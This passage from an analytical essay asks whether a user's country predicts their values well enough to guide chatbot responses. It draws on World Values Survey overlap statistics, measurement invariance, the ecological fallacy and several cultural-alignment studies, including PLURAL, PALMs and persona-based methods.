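Knowing a person's country may not help a developer choose between two replies at all, because average answers in different countries often fall on the same side of the question. Libyans trust science much more than Indians do, but the average person in each of the 60 countries is on the trusting side of the scale. A developer choosing between a reply that relies on science and one that dismisses it would therefore make the same choice for every country. Only 274 of about 41,800 comparisons had both an overlap below 50% and typical answers more than half the scale apart,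 and all 274 were between countries.

If country averages follow a bell curve, an average d of 0.39 means that roughly 11% of the variation in answers lies between countries and 89% within them. Some of the variation within countries is noise. Ahn and colleagues found that about 61% of the variation between Americans' answers was stable. If that held in every country, removing the noise would raise the share between countries to about 16%.

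These results are also evidence against the premise that people fall into distinct groups. Two bell curves of equal size and spread add up to a shape with two peaks only if d is above 2, which means they overlap by less than 32%. At d = 0.39, the combined answers have a single peak, so a method that searched for groups on that question would find none.

This is consistent with *PLURAL*, where a classifier identified a respondent's country from the survey answers 89% of the time, because small differences add up over many questions. Thirty independent questions, each with a d of 0.39, would separate two countries by 2.1 standard deviations, enough to guess a person's country correctly about 86% of the time. But a chatbot has to use the country to guess what one user thinks about one question, and that guess would be right 58% of the time.

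Country is still the most informative of the simple groupings Hanel and colleagues tried. The overlap was about 90% between religious denominations, 96% between groups defined by income, education or age, and 97% between men and women.

### Whether a question means the same in two languages

These comparisons assume that a survey question measures the same thing in every language. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In a simple model, a person's answer is

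answer = a + b × value + error

where "value" is how much the person really cares about the matter, b is how strongly the question responds to it, and a is the starting point that the wording sets for everyone. Translation can change both a and b.

Suppose the translators in the first country translated "take in a parent" with a phrase that implies giving up one's job. People there would give lower ratings however devoted they were to their parents, so *a* would fall. If it fell by 0.8 points, the phrase would account for the whole difference between the two countries in the example, and people in both would hold identical values.

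Researchers test for invariance in stages, checking that the same questions group together in each country, then that b is equal across countries, then that a is equal. If a differs, they can still study how a value relates to other things within each country, but they can't compare the countries' averages. The last condition often fails in surveys of many countries, and a country-level model learns those averages.

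The test requires several questions about each value, because a low starting point and a weak value produce the same answers to a single question. The World Values Survey round that Hanel and colleagues used has one question for each of ten personal values. Wording may therefore have caused some of the differences they measured and hidden some real ones.

People's answering habits can also distort country averages. Respondents in some countries choose the ends of a scale more often. People also judge themselves against their neighbours, so a dutiful son may call himself average if most sons in his country are dutiful. Fischer and Schwartz checked for both habits and ruled them out as explanations of their results.

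Synthetic preference data adds another translation. People answered the survey questions in many languages, but *PLURAL*'s requests and responses are in English. Nobody knows whether an English reply that praises "duty" would appeal to the same people as its Hindi or Japanese version. Researchers could test this by asking bilingual people to choose between the same two replies in each language, some weeks apart.

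### What a country's average implies about one person

Even accurate averages can mislead people who infer how individuals behave from how their groups behave, a mistake called the ecological fallacy. In this invented example, three countries differ in how religious they are and in how many users want a chatbot to give firm moral advice instead of setting out both sides.

| Country | Religious people | Religious people who want firm advice | Others who want it | Whole country |
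|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Second | 50% | 35% | 45% | 40% |
| Third | 80% | 60% | 70% | 62% |

In more religious countries, a larger share of people want firm advice. But within each of the three countries, religious people want it less often than others do, perhaps because they already have a priest to ask. A developer who saw only the national figures would wrongly assume that religious users are more likely to want firm advice, and would offer it to them.

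The same risk applies to groups smaller than countries. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic details help a model predict which comments a particular annotator will call toxic. It used 111,780 labels by 5,002 American annotators, about 22 each. The basic model had a small output layer for each annotator on top of a shared language model. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third kept those layers but assigned annotators to the groups at random.

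| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

(The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. Only 23 annotators were non-binary, so their scores are very uncertain.)

For age, education and sexual orientation too, real groups never did significantly better than random ones, and random groups had the highest average score in most cases. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned from each person's labels any useful information the group could have added.

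Every annotator was American, so the experiment provides no evidence about differences between countries. Each model used one attribute at a time, so it could not learn whether being a man affects ratings differently for graduates and for people who left school early. The comments covered toxicity in general, and the researchers expect group membership to matter more when a text attacks that group. The experiment also didn't cover new users who have made no choices yet, for whom a developer may have only a group average.

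### What people in several countries chose

Two recent studies asked people in different countries about situations closer to what a chatbot handles. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, recruited 200 people through Prolific in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read seven scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with what someone would like to do. In one, a diner in an American restaurant can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. Participants were asked what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. (The researchers report 4,098 valid judgements, though 200 people answering two questions about seven scenarios would give 2,800.)

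Brazilians and Indians were more willing to break the custom themselves than to call breaking it appropriate. Britons leaned slightly the same way, while the reverse was true of Americans and South Africans. *PLURAL*'s evaluators said which reply was typical of their country, and these differences, though modest, are another reason not to treat their judgements as preferences.

Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people see more variety in their own group than in others. If that is the cause, people asked about a foreign country probably rely on a simple idea of it. Differences in group size may also contribute. Agreement was measured as the share of a group that chose the more common answer, which tends to be higher in small groups. Random answers give 75% on average in groups of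 three and 69% in groups of five, so the comparison is fair only if the groups were about the same size.

The country where a scenario took place was a better predictor of whether people followed the custom than the participant's own country. That makes sense, since a Brazilian in an American restaurant has to decide whether to follow the American tipping custom. A chatbot can therefore use country in two ways, as the place a question is about and as a clue to what the user values. The study supports the first use more strongly.

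Language models were poor at predicting which scenarios divided people. The best of the six models reached a correlation of 0.24 with human disagreement. Giving the models a participant's country, age and gender made two of them more accurate and others less accurate.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, studied the morals that readers draw from stories. They machine-translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, giving 588 in total. For a story from Egypt, an Italian reader wrote that life's meaning comes from one's passions, and a Dutch reader wrote that the search for meaning is nonlinear.

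Software then scored how similar the morals for the same story were, with 1 as the maximum. Morals by people who spoke different languages scored 0.42 on average, and morals by people who shared a language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). So two Italians disagreed about a story almost as much as an Italian and a Korean did. With one story per country and three readers per version, the study could easily miss moderate cultural differences. The researchers also discarded about 12% of the morals because they read too much like AI output, though including them didn't change the main results.

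In a second survey, readers in the 14 languages made over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, which form a simple preference dataset. Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story they had just read, and slightly preferred morals by people from their own region and language. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people of any background, although GPT-4o's varied less between languages. A preference dataset that included morals from both sources would therefore have favored the more uniform one.

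### Models trained on one country's choices

*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each country in Community Alignment. Each copy learned from the choices of that country's annotators, along with their age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. Another language model wrote reasons for each choice based on five psychological theories, such as theories of personality and of moral intuition. During DPO, the copies saw those reasons as context but were not trained to reproduce them.

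The researchers scored each copy on how closely its simulated answers about personality, values and morality matched survey answers from people in the country, and on how well it answered questions about cultural norms. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Country | Llama, untrained | Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | Llama trained on choices | Llama trained on choices and written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
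| United States | 0.522 | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.726 |
| India | 0.490 | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.738 |
| Brazil | 0.468 | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.618 |
| France | 0.491 | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.647 |
| Italy | 0.487 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.703 |

("Untrained" here means without any of the country's data.)

Training on choices between chatbot responses brought the models' survey answers closer to those of real people. This tests in reverse the premise that survey answers predict choices, and it means the two are probably related at the level of a whole population. For individuals in PRISM, however, the link between stated values and reasons for a choice was weak.

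It is less clear whether the models learned anything specific to their countries. Training on choices raised Llama's score by 0.10 to 0.16 in all five countries, which may be a general improvement like the one in *PLURAL*'s models. The main results compare each country's copy with other kinds of model, but not with the copies trained for other countries.

Other results are also weaker than they look. In Brazil, France and Italy, Gemini, which had no training on the dataset, beat the copies trained only on choices. Copies also trained on written reasons did better, but Dey and colleagues describe those reasons as plausible explanations, not as the annotators' own. Community Alignment includes many annotators' own explanations, so the researchers could have checked the invented reasons against real ones. On PRISM, they report 68.7% accuracy for Brazil, against 63.5% for Gemini, and a similar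 lead for India. But PRISM has only one participant born in Brazil and nine born in India. The researchers also translated all the non-English data into English, which removes any preference that depends on the language.

### What constructed groups leave out

A simulated user usually belongs to one group, while a real user can belong to several, such as a Sikh nurse who grew up in Birmingham, votes Conservative and has parents in Punjab. Wu and Piper acknowledge that fluency and location can miss people with several affiliations, and Borah and colleagues list religion, class and caste among the things they left out. Adding more labels soon leaves too few people in each group. Five countries, two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and five religions make 600 combinations, and Community Alignment has on average about six people for each.

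Grouping people by country can hide the views of minorities within it. India has roughly 200 million Muslims, yet a single Indian model trained on pooled choices would mostly reflect the Hindu majority. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) represents each country with four personas based on the World Values Survey, in an attempt to capture disagreement within it. Three of the personas are age groups and the fourth is a national average. They disagree with one another on only about one scenario in ten, so religious or regional minorities are unlikely to have much influence.

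Constructed groups also stay fixed, while the values of the people they represent may change. In the World Values Survey, the oldest and youngest respondents' answers about how much they valued excitement and adventure overlapped by only 65%. Hanel and colleagues can't tell whether people value adventure less as they age or whether later generations value it more. If the generations differ, national averages will shift as older people die, and a model trained on an old survey will become outdated.

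Finally, groups built to disagree leave out the views people share. In 28 of the 60 countries, the typical respondent gave domestic violence the lowest possible score for justifiability. Rwandans were the most tolerant of it, but the average Rwandan still rated it closer to unjustifiable than justifiable. If a designer turned the gap between Rwanda and Sweden into two opposed groups, one group would defend domestic violence, a view the average person doesn't hold in any of the 60 countries.

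### The case for country-level data

Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that a model's default answers are closest to one population's values, so a company that deploys it worldwide applies those values everywhere, including in countries left out of the data. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Answers varied by country, for example on whether to favour the young over the old, and language models answer more like Western respondents than like others. The countries whose values are furthest from a model's defaults also tend to have the least data and computing power to correct those defaults.

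The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues gives this argument some support in the case of everyday requests, since 61% of Americans but only 35% of Indians chose Llama's default response. *What Kinds of Value Motives*, a study of moral attitudes, also cites research in which a country's average values predicted its people's moral attitudes.

Crude country-level information can help models answer more like a country's people. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested their four personas on crash dilemmas in 20 countries with seven models, without retraining. The personas narrowed the gap between the models' answers and those of each country's people by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. A paragraph describing the country's values barely changed the models' answers. The method works only where survey records exist, which is about 66 countries and territories.

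How long a developer should rely on a user's country depends on the subject. In the invented example about taking in a parent, knowing that a user lives in the second country gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 that she wants her chatbot to suggest it. If she follows her own leaning 80% of the time, one relevant choice of hers gives odds of 4 to 1 by itself. On sexual morality in Pakistan or the Netherlands, the country alone gives odds of about 32 to 1, and it would take three of the user's choices to give stronger evidence. A developer could start from the country's usual answer and let the user's own choices override it, which on most subjects would take only one or two.
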